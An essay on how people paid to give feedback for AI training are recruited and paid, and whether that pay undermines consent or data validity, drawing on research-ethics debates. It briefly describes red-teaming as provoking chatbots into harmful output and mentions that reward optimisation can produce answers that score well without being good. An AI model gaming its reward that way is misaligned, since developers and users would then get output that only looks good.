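# Payment, undue inducement and the validity of human feedback used to train AI

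## How people are paid to give feedback to AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers mainly use it on language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next. A model trained only to predict text will often continue a question instead of answering it, and human feedback makes it more likely to give the answers people want.

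Some feedback comes free from users who click a thumbs-up, but developers buy much of the rest. The people who sell it, called contributors here, appear in contracts and advertisements as labellers, annotators, AI trainers or experts. Most never deal with the developer directly. Tara Milutis, in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier as middlemen that recruit professionals and supply their work to companies like OpenAI and Meta.

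### From a choice on a screen to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model produces two answers, A and B. A contributor who has the developer's written instructions reads both and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in November 2026) describes screens that offer a scale of five or eight points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce the result to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The label also doesn't show that the chosen answer is right, since both answers could be wrong.

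OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example of a model trained on paid human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. Ranking several answers at once saves time because a ranking of four yields six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting how much people will like it.

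The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives the answer with the higher reward an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give A a 73% chance.

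Training uses the formula to infer the unknown rewards from contributors' choices. The computer adjusts the reward model until those choices are as probable as possible. In the example, the formula already favoured A, so a label for A widens the gap between the rewards a little, while a label for B narrows it with a push nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). A single surprising label therefore has more influence than a single expected one, whether the surprise came from an unusual but thoughtful judgement or from a careless click.

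In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on the demonstrations, because this kind of training can produce answers that score well without being good. No person labels anything at this stage. The reward model replaces the contributors in judging answers to prompts they never saw, which allowed a few dozen people to shape a product for very many. Contributors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

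According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers keep updating their preference data and reward models. Lambert explains that old labels lose value because labels work best when they compare answers from the current model or a closely related one. Buyers therefore order labels in batches. In his example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

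### Writing answers and attacking models

A demonstration takes more effort than a label because the contributor has to compose the answer. The model then learns to reproduce that text, including any errors or habits of style, whereas a label only shifts a score slightly. For professionals, part of the risk lies in what they give away. Lora Kelley, in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), describes contractors whose paid work helps make their own jobs obsolete.

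Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly so that the developer can find and correct the fault. A contributor might spend an afternoon coaxing a chatbot into encouraging self-harm or explaining how to hurt someone. Developers use the record of attempts and responses to test a model before release or to train it to respond differently. The main risk to the contributor is exposure to disturbing material, which the job requires them to think up and read. Ordinary labelling carries some of this risk too. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, asked their contractors to flag sexual content, violence and encouragement of self-harm.

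These differences affect what people agree to and what makes their data useful. Accepting money to compare cleaning tips is a smaller commitment than accepting it to provoke a model into describing abuse. A successful attack is useful even if only one contributor in a thousand would have thought of it, whereas a preference label is supposed to be evidence of what other people would choose.

### How much human judgement developers still buy

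Developers now have cheaper sources of feedback. A second AI model can compare the two answers in the contributor's place, and a program can check a sum or run code. For questions with no checkable answer, a model can grade against a rubric, a list of written criteria for that prompt. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while AI feedback costs less than a cent.

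By his account, AI has replaced people more in some tasks than in others. Models now write most example answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed to settle the correct answers in the tests that developers use to measure models. Outsiders don't know how much human and how much AI preference data goes into the latest models.

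Company disclosures show that AI developers continue to use paid workers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that the training data for its Claude 4 models included material from "data-labeling services and paid contractors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, listed its paid workers' jobs as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms. The Next Web reports a considerable volume of contractor conversations in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Kelley reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of just over $130 each.

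Rubric-based grading also still involves people. Some contributors now write the criteria, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. This makes the quality of each piece of paid work more important, because a model may apply one badly chosen criterion to thousands of answers.

### Forms of payment and current rates

Advertisements usually quote an hourly rate, but some jobs pay a fixed price per task, which makes hourly earnings depend on speed and gives contributors a reason to hurry. Either can come with a bonus. A participation payment is for taking part, whatever the quality of the answers, while a performance payment depends on how much work someone does or how good the buyer judges it to be.

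In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that language tasks usually have no clearly correct label, so a buyer of preference labels cannot easily tell an unusual taste from a lack of effort. They study a contract with base pay plus a bonus for contributors who pass a check on golden questions, which are tasks with a known answer mixed in among the ordinary ones. They argue that golden questions for preference labels should be comparisons where one answer is almost certainly better but which look like all the others.

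Applicants do some of the work before they receive any pay. The research platform Prolific asks them to take a 10-to-15-minute skills test before they can join and start earning, according to its advertisement *AI Training Specialist* (2026). According to the business-research publisher Contrary Research, Mercor's candidates do a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, and some roles also require written exercises.

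The highest rates go to people with scarce expertise. In October 2026, recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. EconoTimes puts Mercor's average that month at $110, and cautions that listings do not show how common specialist assignments are or how steadily people can find paid work. TechCentral.ie reports that rates on LinkedIn's marketplace for this work run from $40 for linguists and safety testers to $150 for senior software engineers.

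General work pays far less than expert work. Futurism reports that Mercor ended a project for Meta with a base rate of $21 an hour and invited the contractors to join a very similar one at $16. A survey of 160 data workers in the United States, published by the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Expertise does not explain all of the difference in pay. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 that range from $12 on one platform to $300 on another, partly because the two recruit in different countries.

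Advertised rates also overstate what people earn for their time. Only 30% of the workers in the CWA survey said they were paid while waiting for tasks, and about a quarter waited more than eight hours a week. Someone who earns the survey's median wage for the median 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes under $12 an hour overall. Unpaid training and meetings can lower the rate further. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two Outlier contributors, one in Portugal and one in the United States, said they made around $4 to $5 an hour once they counted unpaid work. These are only two people's estimates, so they don't show how common such earnings are. Pay for feedback ranges from a few dollars an hour to several hundred, and the people who receive it include lawyers with a lucrative sideline and workers who need the money for rent.

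### What makes a label valid

A label is valid if it records the considered judgement the developer assumes it does, and comes from the people the developer assumes it represents. A contributor who clicks without reading produces an invalid label, even if the click happens to pick the better answer. A careful label is also invalid if the developer treats it as the view of the general public when it comes from a narrow group with unusual tastes.

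Whether feedback is valid depends on what the developer claims the data shows. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could rightly choose one response under the first instruction and a different one under the second. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional contributors follow such instructions or their own values. Ouyang and colleagues said their labels mostly represented their labellers and researchers, not any "broader notion of 'human values'". They also noted that labellers may misread what a prompt's writer wanted because they see only the prompt.

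A reward model can predict its contributors' choices well even when those choices differ from what the researchers wanted. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on text, the researchers and hired labellers each picked the best of four samples. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers warned that asking the same labellers to evaluate the finished model would show only that it had fitted those labellers' judgements, which might not capture what mattered.

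Labels can contain random or systematic error. Random errors point in no particular direction, so averaging many labels reduces them. Systematic errors point the same way, as when labelers share a habit of choosing the longer answer, and averaging doesn't remove them however many labels the developer buys. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data suffer more from random error and AI feedback more from systematic error. But payment could add either kind. Tired contributors on a piece rate might click at random, or they might all learn which answers get their work approved.

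When a person badly needs money, an offer of payment may compromise their consent to do the work. This worry is usually called undue inducement, meaning an offer so attractive that it impairs the decision to accept it.

The question about validity is whether payment changes who contributes or what they answer, so that the labels no longer record the judgements developers think they do. This is separate from whether the payment is an undue inducement. A lawyer with plenty of other work can freely accept $400 an hour and then rush through the comparisons, and someone who took the job because the rent was due can label every pair carefully.

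## Arguments about when payment spoils consent

Most arguments about payment and consent come from medical research, where a healthy volunteer can earn several thousand dollars by testing a new drug. In that field, consent is valid if a competent person understands what taking part involves and agrees voluntarily. US regulations require ethics boards, which review studies on people before they start, to minimise coercion and undue influence (another name for undue inducement). The regulations define neither term, as Largent and Fernandez Lynch explain in *Paying Research Participants* (2017). They also don't mention exploitation, which many writers on payment now consider the more common wrong.

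### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

Millum and Garnett's *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019) sets out the standard test for coercion, which comes from the philosophers Alan Wertheimer and Franklin Miller. The test has two conditions. The person making the proposal must threaten to violate the other person's rights, or to leave an obligation to them unmet, if they refuse, and the other person must have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A robber who demands your money or your life meets both conditions. A surgeon who warns a patient with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation does not, even though refusing may be just as dangerous, because the surgeon isn't proposing to take away anything the patient has a right to.

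Suppose a platform owes a contributor $600 for finished work and will release the money only if she spends a week provoking a chatbot into describing child abuse. If she cannot manage without the $600, the platform is coercing her. If the platform instead paid her the $600 and offered another $600 for the week's work, it would not be coercing her, because she could decline and still have the money she was owed. Threatening to close her account is a harder case, since a freelancer may have no right to further work.

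Undue inducement works through an offer. For example, a man who has recently recovered from an eating disorder might accept an advertised $120 an hour to coax a chatbot into promoting extreme diets, even though he knows that reading about them could set him back. The money may have spoiled his decision even though nobody threatened him.

Exploitation concerns the fairness of the terms. Suppose $20 an hour is a fair rate for comparing answers in some city, and a vendor offers $8 to people who have no other work. A contributor could know the fair rate, think it over and sensibly accept, because $8 is better than nothing. Largent and Fernandez Lynch, drawing on Wertheimer, describe this kind of deal as mutually beneficial and consensual exploitation. The vendor takes unfair advantage of the contributor, but she gains from the deal and her consent is valid.

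Even people who apply the concepts of coercion and undue influence professionally tend to conflate them. In *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*, Largent, Grady and colleagues (2012) surveyed 610 American ethics-board members and other research-ethics professionals, a 44% response rate among those with working email addresses. Of the respondents, 91% agreed that threatening people with harm for not taking part is coercion, but 82% also thought that an offer of payment coerces people if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative. They then read about Mary, who had lost her job and joined an early malaria vaccine study because she felt she had no reasonable alternative. Only 24% saw coercion in her case, while 64% saw undue influence.

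In the same survey, 81% of respondents considered an offer undue if it causes someone to take part who otherwise wouldn't. By that standard, almost every wage is an undue inducement. Largent, Grady and colleagues doubt that the respondents would object to a $1,000 fee that persuades a bioethicist to give a talk. They suspect, but did not test, that many professionals hold research to a standard they apply almost nowhere else.

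### Three accounts of undue inducement

Writers disagree about how an undue offer spoils a decision. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) distinguish three accounts in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*.

On one account, payment spoils consent when it distorts a person's perception of risk. A large sum leads them to underestimate the danger or stop thinking about it, so they agree to something they don't properly understand. This is different from accepting a danger because the money makes it worthwhile. Someone who would take a one-in-a-thousand risk for $5,000 but not for $50 has not misjudged anything. Al and colleagues think experiments give little support to the claim that high pay distorts the perception of risk, and that it may even make people more cautious because they read it as a sign of danger.

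Another account, which goes back to the bioethicist Ruth Macklin in 1981, concerns people who hide facts that would exclude them from a study. Largent and Fernandez Lynch illustrate it with two invented volunteers. Ashley has had cancer and conceals it to join a well-paid trial of a treatment that could make the disease return. Brian joins a weight-loss study without revealing that he is already in another one, and they stipulate that this adds no risk to him and only spoils the researchers' data. They count both as cases of undue influence, partly because volunteers often can't tell which exclusion rules protect them and which protect the science. That gives researchers a sensible reason to worry about both lies, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with Brian's consent, since he understood the study and wanted to join it.

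On the remaining account, an offer is undue if someone who would rather refuse it cannot resist it. Grady (2001), in *Money for Research Participation*, takes the idea from the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who place influences on a scale from controlling to noncontrolling. Beyond some point, an influence controls the decision and the person makes an unwelcome choice. Al and colleagues give the example of someone who distrusts the researchers and strongly prefers not to take part, but enrols because the money is too hard to turn down. This can happen even if the study is safe and the person understands it perfectly.

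The man with the eating disorder could fall under any of these accounts. He might persuade himself that the material won't affect him. He might know that it will, and deny his medical history on a screening form. Or he might know the danger, disclose his history and dread the work, yet be unable to turn down $120 an hour. Clearer information would help in the first situation and better screening in the second, but the size of the offer is itself the problem only in the third.

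### Emanuel's argument that the worry is mistaken

The American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel has called undue inducement "nonsense on stilts", at least where an ethics board has approved the research. His argument, which Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch restate in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer*, can be set out like this:

1. An inducement is undue only if it leads someone to do something unreasonably against their own interests.
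2. Independent review approves a study only if taking part is reasonable, without counting the payment as a benefit.
3. Adding money cannot make a reasonable choice unreasonable.
4. Therefore no payment for joining an approved study is undue, however large it is.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends heavily on the definition in the opening premise. Stuart Rennie, in Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, points out that on Emanuel's view only excessive risk makes an inducement unethical, so researchers may in principle offer enormous sums for safe studies. Emanuel can accept that consequence, but his definition is harder to accept for anyone who thinks that acting against one's will is bad even when it is harmless. If a woman despises an AI company but reluctantly spends a safe afternoon comparing answers for it because she needs the money, Emanuel's definition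 rules out undue inducement regardless of how she came to agree.

The premise about ethics review is too strong. Boards judge whether a study is reasonable for a population, but Largent and Fernandez Lynch show that it can still be unreasonable for individual members. A procedure that occasionally leaves people with numb fingers might be acceptable for most volunteers but disastrous for a concert pianist, and no board would think to exclude pianists. A devout Jehovah's Witness might be tempted into a study that involves a blood transfusion. For these people, a large payment could be undue despite the board's approval. Largent and Fernandez Lynch still agree with Emanuel about most people, and they add that the pianist may decide, thinking clearly, that the money matters more.

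The argument also depends on effective review. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch write that if the oversight system can't reliably keep out unreasonable studies, researchers shouldn't invite people to take part, however much they pay. So if no independent body has examined a red-teaming task, the argument doesn't show that a high rate for it is harmless.

The claim that money can't make a reasonable choice unreasonable seems the hardest of the three to dispute. Largent and Fernandez Lynch imagine a neighbour, Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. If it is reasonable for her to shovel your drive for nothing, it doesn't become unreasonable when you offer her $10 or $1,000. If she has a heart condition that could make shovelling lethal, shovelling was unreasonable before you offered any money.

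This works because there is only one drive to approve. A drug trial is similar, since its protocol fixes how much of the drug each volunteer takes, but an hourly wage often leaves the amount of work open. Suppose five hours a week of reading violent material does a contributor no lasting harm and forty hours does. At $15 an hour she might fit in five hours around another job, while at $60 she might give up the other job and do forty. The higher rate would then have led her to take on an unreasonable week of work, even though no single hour of it is unreasonable. A reviewer could deal with this by limiting the hours instead of the rate, which would be in the spirit of Emanuel's view, but someone would then have to approve the amount of work as well as the task.

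### The case for protecting voluntariness

Macklin's objection to payment goes beyond concealment. In a 1989 passage that Millum and Garnett quote, she argues that paying patients to be research subjects is likely to be coercive and so to violate the requirement that participation be fully voluntary. By Wertheimer and Miller's test, payment isn't coercive, because an offer of money isn't a threat. But her concern about voluntariness can still hold.

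Grady is more cautious and thinks that money could be an undue inducement in rare circumstances, such as when a destitute person has no other way to get a comparable amount. But she opposes banning payment, arguing that most volunteers who come for the money have other ways to earn it and can refuse. She would disallow large sums meant simply to entice people or outbid other studies, and would keep pay close to local wages for similar unskilled work.

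Al and colleagues argue for limiting incentives mainly to protect voluntariness. They accept that people can act voluntarily for money, as most workers do, and that some reluctance is harmless. To decide when reluctance becomes a problem, they borrow the philosopher John Christman's idea that a decision is not really a person's own if they would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how they came to make it. Researchers can't observe this alienation directly, so Al and colleagues propose checking whether regret and dropout are more common than in comparable trials with smaller incentives. They also worry about justice, because the healthy people who volunteer for trials are already mostly poor and bigger incentives might draw in even more poor people. They conclude that incentives should stay small and suggest a limit of 100 euros.

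They offer the figure as practical guidance until there is better evidence. They acknowledge that a large incentive for one group may be small for another, and that research on how incentives affect voluntariness is lacking. So their argument establishes that an irresistible offer would be a distinct wrong, but not how often such offers occur or that they begin near 100 euros.

It is also hard to tell people who can't refuse an offer from people who choose to accept it. Both take the money and may say that they had no choice. Regret seems a reasonable sign that someone couldn't refuse. Dropout is a worse one, especially in paid work, because the contributors who most need the wage are the least able to leave. A project that held people against their wishes might therefore have an unusually low dropout rate.

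### Reimbursement, compensation and incentives

The 100-euro limit applies to only one kind of payment. Al and colleagues sort payments by their justification. Reimbursement covers expenses, such as a train fare to the clinic. Compensation makes up for time and inconvenience. An incentive is any further money that researchers offer purely to get people to enrol. Respondents in the 2012 survey made similar distinctions. 98% accepted reimbursing healthy volunteers and 94% accepted compensating them for time and inconvenience, but only 58% accepted offering them an incentive and 37% accepted paying them for risk.

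The philosopher Joanna Różyńska objects to this classification in *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* (2022). According to Al and colleagues, she argues that the classification mixes two criteria. Reimbursement leaves participants no worse off financially, and compensation leaves them with extra money in return for their time and burdens. Both terms describe how a payment affects participants' finances, while "incentive" describes what the researcher intends. A single payment of $200 can therefore compensate a volunteer for a day in a clinic and also be the reason she came.

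Al and colleagues reply that the categories stay separate if one asks what justifies each part of a payment. If $150 of a $200 payment is fair for the day, the other $50 is an incentive. This is workable where there is some independent idea of a fair amount, but it exposes a weakness in their own proposal. Whether a person can refuse an offer depends on how much she needs the total, however it is labelled. If $200 is more than a reluctant volunteer can turn down, calling all of it compensation won't make her decision any more voluntary. Al and colleagues can answer that people have a claim to fair compensation but not to an incentive, so the incentive is the part researchers are free to cut. That is a good reason to cut it first, but it concerns fairness more than voluntariness.

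Most money for feedback work is a wage, and a wage serves several of these purposes at once. The $170 an hour that recruiters have advertised for specialists in condensed matter physics pays for time, rewards a scarce skill and attracts people who could earn well elsewhere. There is no obvious way to decide how much of it is an incentive. A limit of 100 euros on all pay would rule out even one hour of work at that rate, which nobody in this debate proposes. The limit applies more naturally to money that doesn't pay for work, such as a signing bonus.

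### The opposite worry: pay that is too low

Largent and Fernandez Lynch think that ethics boards worry too much about high payments and should start by asking whether a payment is high enough. Boards often keep payments low as a precaution, which protects the few people whom a large offer might unduly influence but underpays the many who simply want fair pay. Low payment can also leave a study with too few volunteers to be useful, in which case those who did enrol took risks for nothing. They suggest judging fairness by what people in the area would usually receive for similar time and burdens, even if a particular volunteer couldn't get such work.

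They don't want boards to forbid every exploitative study. Cate may prefer $10 for clearing the snow to no job at all, even if $50 would be fair, and a rule against the $10 offer would leave her with nothing. Mutually beneficial exploitation is awkward because the person offering $10 treats her worse than they should, but still better than the neighbours who offered her nothing.

Their view has gained ground. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) published an open letter whose 64 signatories hold that undue influence from money is rare among adults capable of consenting and that underpayment is far more common. They cite a 2022 statement by Jerry Menikoff, then the US official in charge of protecting research participants, that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence. They also reverse the argument from justice,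 arguing that if low pay puts off everyone who can afford to refuse, a ceiling on payment moves the burdens of research onto poorer people. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, which examines payment in Kenya, describes an international version of this problem called "ethics dumping", in which sponsors choose poor settings because small payments are attractive there. A company deciding where to buy labels has the same incentive.

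The worries about exploitation and undue inducement appear to conflict, because raising pay makes exploitation less likely but makes the offer harder to refuse. Largent and Fernandez Lynch accept that it may be impossible to avoid both wrongs completely, and they choose higher pay because more people stand to benefit from it.

Cutting pay often fails to restore the freedom to refuse, which weakens the case for cutting it. Millum and Garnett describe a drug study in a region where most people live on less than a dollar a day. The researchers offer $100, and the local ethics committee calls this coercive and demands a large reduction. If the researchers cut the payment to $20, it would still be at least three weeks' income, and parents with hungry children would find it nearly as hard to turn down. They would be about as unfree as before but receive $80 less. Cutting pay protects voluntariness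 only for people who would reluctantly accept the higher offer but could refuse the lower one. Such people certainly exist, but the poorest may not be among them.

### Whether poverty makes consent invalid

The appendicitis patient gives us a good reason to think that people who desperately need money can still validly consent to things they do for it. His alternative is death, yet his consent to the operation is valid, and a surgeon who ignored it would be making a serious mistake. Grady draws on a distinction between freedom, having more than one acceptable option, and autonomy, being able to decide for oneself. A person can have autonomy without freedom. She cites a US government committee's survey of patients in research, in which 31% felt they had no choice but to take part because they had few medical alternatives, while more than 98% felt that the decision had been their own. Those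 patients lacked treatment rather than money, but their answers suggest that people can feel they have no choice and still regard a decision as theirs.

If poverty invalidated consent, no poor person could validly accept a job they needed, and an employer who wanted to act properly could hire only people with savings.

Millum and Garnett take the discomfort seriously without drawing that conclusion. They describe a second kind of coercion, "coercion as subjection", that leaves consent valid. It has three conditions: the person acts because it is their only way to avoid something they find unacceptably bad; someone else got them to act by helping to make it the only way; and that other person is acting for purposes the first doesn't share. In their example, a starving man accepts dangerous and degrading work in return for food. His consent is valid and his life goes better overall, but he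 loses something by having to serve another person's ends. This loss counts among a study's harms, like pain and boredom, and better pay can help make up for it.

Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch reply that researchers who find people already poor have not removed any of their options, so they have not helped to make the study the only acceptable one. Offering one more option leaves the participants entirely better off. This defence of medical researchers seems largely right, but an AI developer might not always be able to use it. A translator might lose her clients to a company's translation model, then accept work from the same company correcting that model's output. The company would have helped to remove her alternatives, even if it violated none of her rights. Her consent would still be valid on Millum and Garnett's view, but the company couldn't claim that it had merely found her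 in difficulty.

Poverty can damage consent by leaving someone too frightened or exhausted to take in what they are agreeing to. In *Compensation for cures*, Anomaly and Savulescu (2019) otherwise favour letting researchers pay any amount, but they accept that desperation can make consent invalid. They rely on screening to exclude people too desperate to understand the risks. On this view, consent is invalid because the person doesn't understand the risks, which a researcher can check, rather than because the person is poor.

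### Why few people call dangerous wages undue

Societies let people mine coal, build skyscrapers and fight fires for money, and few people object that the wages are irresistible. Anomaly and Savulescu use such jobs to defend large payments in challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a treatment. They argue that employers exploit poor workers by paying them too little for dangerous work, and that the remedy is safety rules plus "danger money". Largent and Fernandez Lynch likewise see no reason to treat research differently from the army or the police.

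Al and colleagues answer that taking part in a trial differs from ordinary work. Most jobs call for some skill, while a trial mostly requires people to let others use their bodies to test something. People have a special interest in controlling what happens to their bodies, and medicine depends on public trust, so the standard of voluntariness should be higher for joining a trial than for taking a job.

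These reasons apply poorly to feedback work. Comparing answers takes judgement, writing them takes knowledge, and neither involves anyone else using the contributor's body. If Al and colleagues are right about what makes trials special, most feedback work is closer to office work. Red-teaming is less clear because, although it takes ingenuity, part of what the buyer pays for is the contributor's willingness to endure the model's output.

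The comparison with dangerous jobs doesn't support unlimited pay on its own, however. Miners and scaffolders work under safety rules that forbid some risks at any wage, and Anomaly and Savulescu make their case conditional on similar protections. Those rules do what ethics review does in Emanuel's argument. Some writers would even use dangerous jobs to set the limit on research risk. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings*, list proposals to cap the risk to healthy volunteers at the level of firefighting or of donating a kidney, and a proposal for no cap. People seem to accept high wages for dangerous work when someone has already decided how much danger is acceptable.

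### Preference labels

Comparing two answers about removing a wine stain poses very little danger to a contributor, so payment is unlikely to make her overlook a serious risk. She is more likely to misjudge her earnings, for instance by forgetting to account for unpaid waiting. Telling her what people typically earn would correct this serious misunderstanding, while lowering the rate would only reduce her income.

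Concealment in this work usually resembles Brian's case. Someone who invents a degree or hides where they live to qualify for a better-paid project may damage the data without putting themselves at risk. Their consent is valid, but the buyer has agreed on the basis of false information.

More offers are objectionable under the irresistibility account. Suppose a contributor believes that the company's models will put her friends out of work, but labels answers anyway because her rent is due. The task is as safe as Cate's snow-shovelling, so Emanuel would see no undue inducement. Al and colleagues might see it if she would disown the decision on reflection. Even so, exploitation seems a more likely wrong than undue inducement in the lowest-paid ordinary labelling, because a rate of $8 may be unfair without invalidating her consent.

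### Demonstrations

A good hourly rate might distract a professional writer from the risk that her example answers will help a model to replace her. But even if she understands that risk, she may be right to accept. If thousands of others are contributing, her refusal won't protect her profession, and she would lose the fee and, eventually, the work. Each contributor can make a reasonable choice and the profession can still end up worse off. In such cases no individual's decision is at fault, which suggests that the remedy, if there should be one, lies in collective bargaining or policy rather than in the consent form.

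Concealment in this kind of work can also harm outsiders. A lawyer might adapt confidential documents into her example answers and tell the vendor that she invented them. She may be at little risk of discovery, but her clients never agreed to this use of the documents.

The highest rates for demonstrations are also not necessarily the hardest to refuse. A civil rights attorney with a full practice can turn down $400 an hour, while an unemployed translator with no savings may be unable to turn down $20. A rule that flagged offers by their size would flag only the attorney's.

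### Red-teaming

All three accounts apply to red-teaming. A contributor usually has to agree before seeing the material, and may have little idea how a month of it will affect her. High pay could make her less inclined to ask about the effects. She might also hide a history of trauma on a screening questionnaire, which would put her in Ashley's position, since the question is meant to protect her. And she might come to hate the work but continue because nothing else pays as well. Her initial consent doesn't cover this last possibility well, so it would make sense to ask for her consent again when the topic changes or the hours increase.

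Paying less would be a poor response to the dangers of this work, because the material would be just as disturbing and the people still willing to read it would tend to be those with the fewest alternatives. *Payment in challenge studies* argues for paying volunteers for risk, which most of the research-ethics professionals in the 2012 survey thought impermissible. The argument seems at least as good for people whose job is to provoke a machine into abusive behaviour. Emanuel's condition still applies, so someone other than the buyer should first judge that the task and the number of hours spent on it are reasonable.

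A buyer could also make the offer easier to refuse, without lowering the pay, by ensuring that the contributor has other paid work. Refusing a red-teaming task that pays $40 an hour costs her $15 an hour if the platform guarantees her ordinary comparison work at $25, but the whole $40 if it has nothing else for her.

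## Whether research-ethics rules cover people who train AI

Emanuel argues that no payment for approved research is undue, but he assumes that an ethics board has already judged the task reasonable. In the United States, the Common Rule determines which research has to go before a board. These federal regulations grew out of abuses in medical and behavioural research, and they protect "human subjects". Many people who train AI probably aren't human subjects under these regulations, even when a university pays them.

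### The Common Rule's definition

The regulations cover only research, which means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. They define a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research does either of these things:

1. gets information or biological samples by interacting with the person or intervening on them, and then uses, studies or analyses what they got; or
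2. gets, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that could identify the person.

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) show in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that whether research-ethics rules cover crowdworkers depends heavily on whether the information collected is about them. A patient's blood pressure reading is about the patient, even if the researcher's aim is to learn about everyone with the same disease. When a researcher pays someone to mark the verbs in a sentence, the answer comes from that person but is about the sentence.

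Some AI research does study contributors. Kaushik and co-authors ran an experiment in which one group wrote questions about a passage for $0.15 each, while another group earned an extra $0.15 for each question that an AI model got wrong. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to learn how each arrangement changed what people wrote, which made the writers human subjects. A team that used the bonus only to build a dataset could pay the same people the same amount for the same work without studying them.

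Research on human subjects doesn't always need a full review. A study can be exempt if it involves only harmless tasks and consenting adults, provided that the records don't identify anyone or that a leak wouldn't harm the participants. Researchers still have to describe the study to the board, which decides whether it's exempt.

### Research staff or research subjects

Ethics boards disagree about ordinary labelling. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College suggesting that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside the rules. Under Loyola University's guidance, the rules cover any study in which researchers interact with participants and publish the data, regardless of whom the data are about. A labelling project could therefore need review on one campus but not on another.

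Kaushik and colleagues argue that most labellers are best understood as extra research staff. They reason that people who can do the same task should be classified the same way when they do it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves and hire people only for larger ones. In one study, for example, the researchers highlighted the passages that supported each label, and a later team paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks through online platforms) to do the same job. By this reasoning, either both groups were research staff or both were human subjects.

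Treating hired labellers and researchers who label their own data alike leaves open whether both are human subjects or both are staff. But a researcher who labels her own data doesn't seem to be experimenting on herself, and her labels are a tool for producing knowledge rather than evidence about her. If giving a research team useful information were enough to make someone a human subject, every laboratory assistant would be one. Kaushik and colleagues call this absurd and conclude that hired labellers are staff too.

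Kaushik and colleagues argue that whether people are employees or independent contractors changes what they are entitled to, but doesn't turn their work into research on them. This is their reply to the objection that the law often treats people differently even when they do identical work. The reply seems right, though it also means that calling contributors staff does not give them the protections that staff usually have.

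The symmetry argument is convincing for tasks where any careful person would give the same answer. It is weaker for preference labels, because replacing the contributors with researchers may change the data. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers and hired labellers picked the same best answer less than half the time, so a developer who wants to know what people like can't treat the two groups as interchangeable. A reward model also uses a sample of people's choices to predict what others will choose, which resembles the social-science research that Kaushik and colleagues classify as research on human subjects. They could answer that the developer wants to learn which answers are good and has no interest in the contributors, though whether that is true depends on the project.

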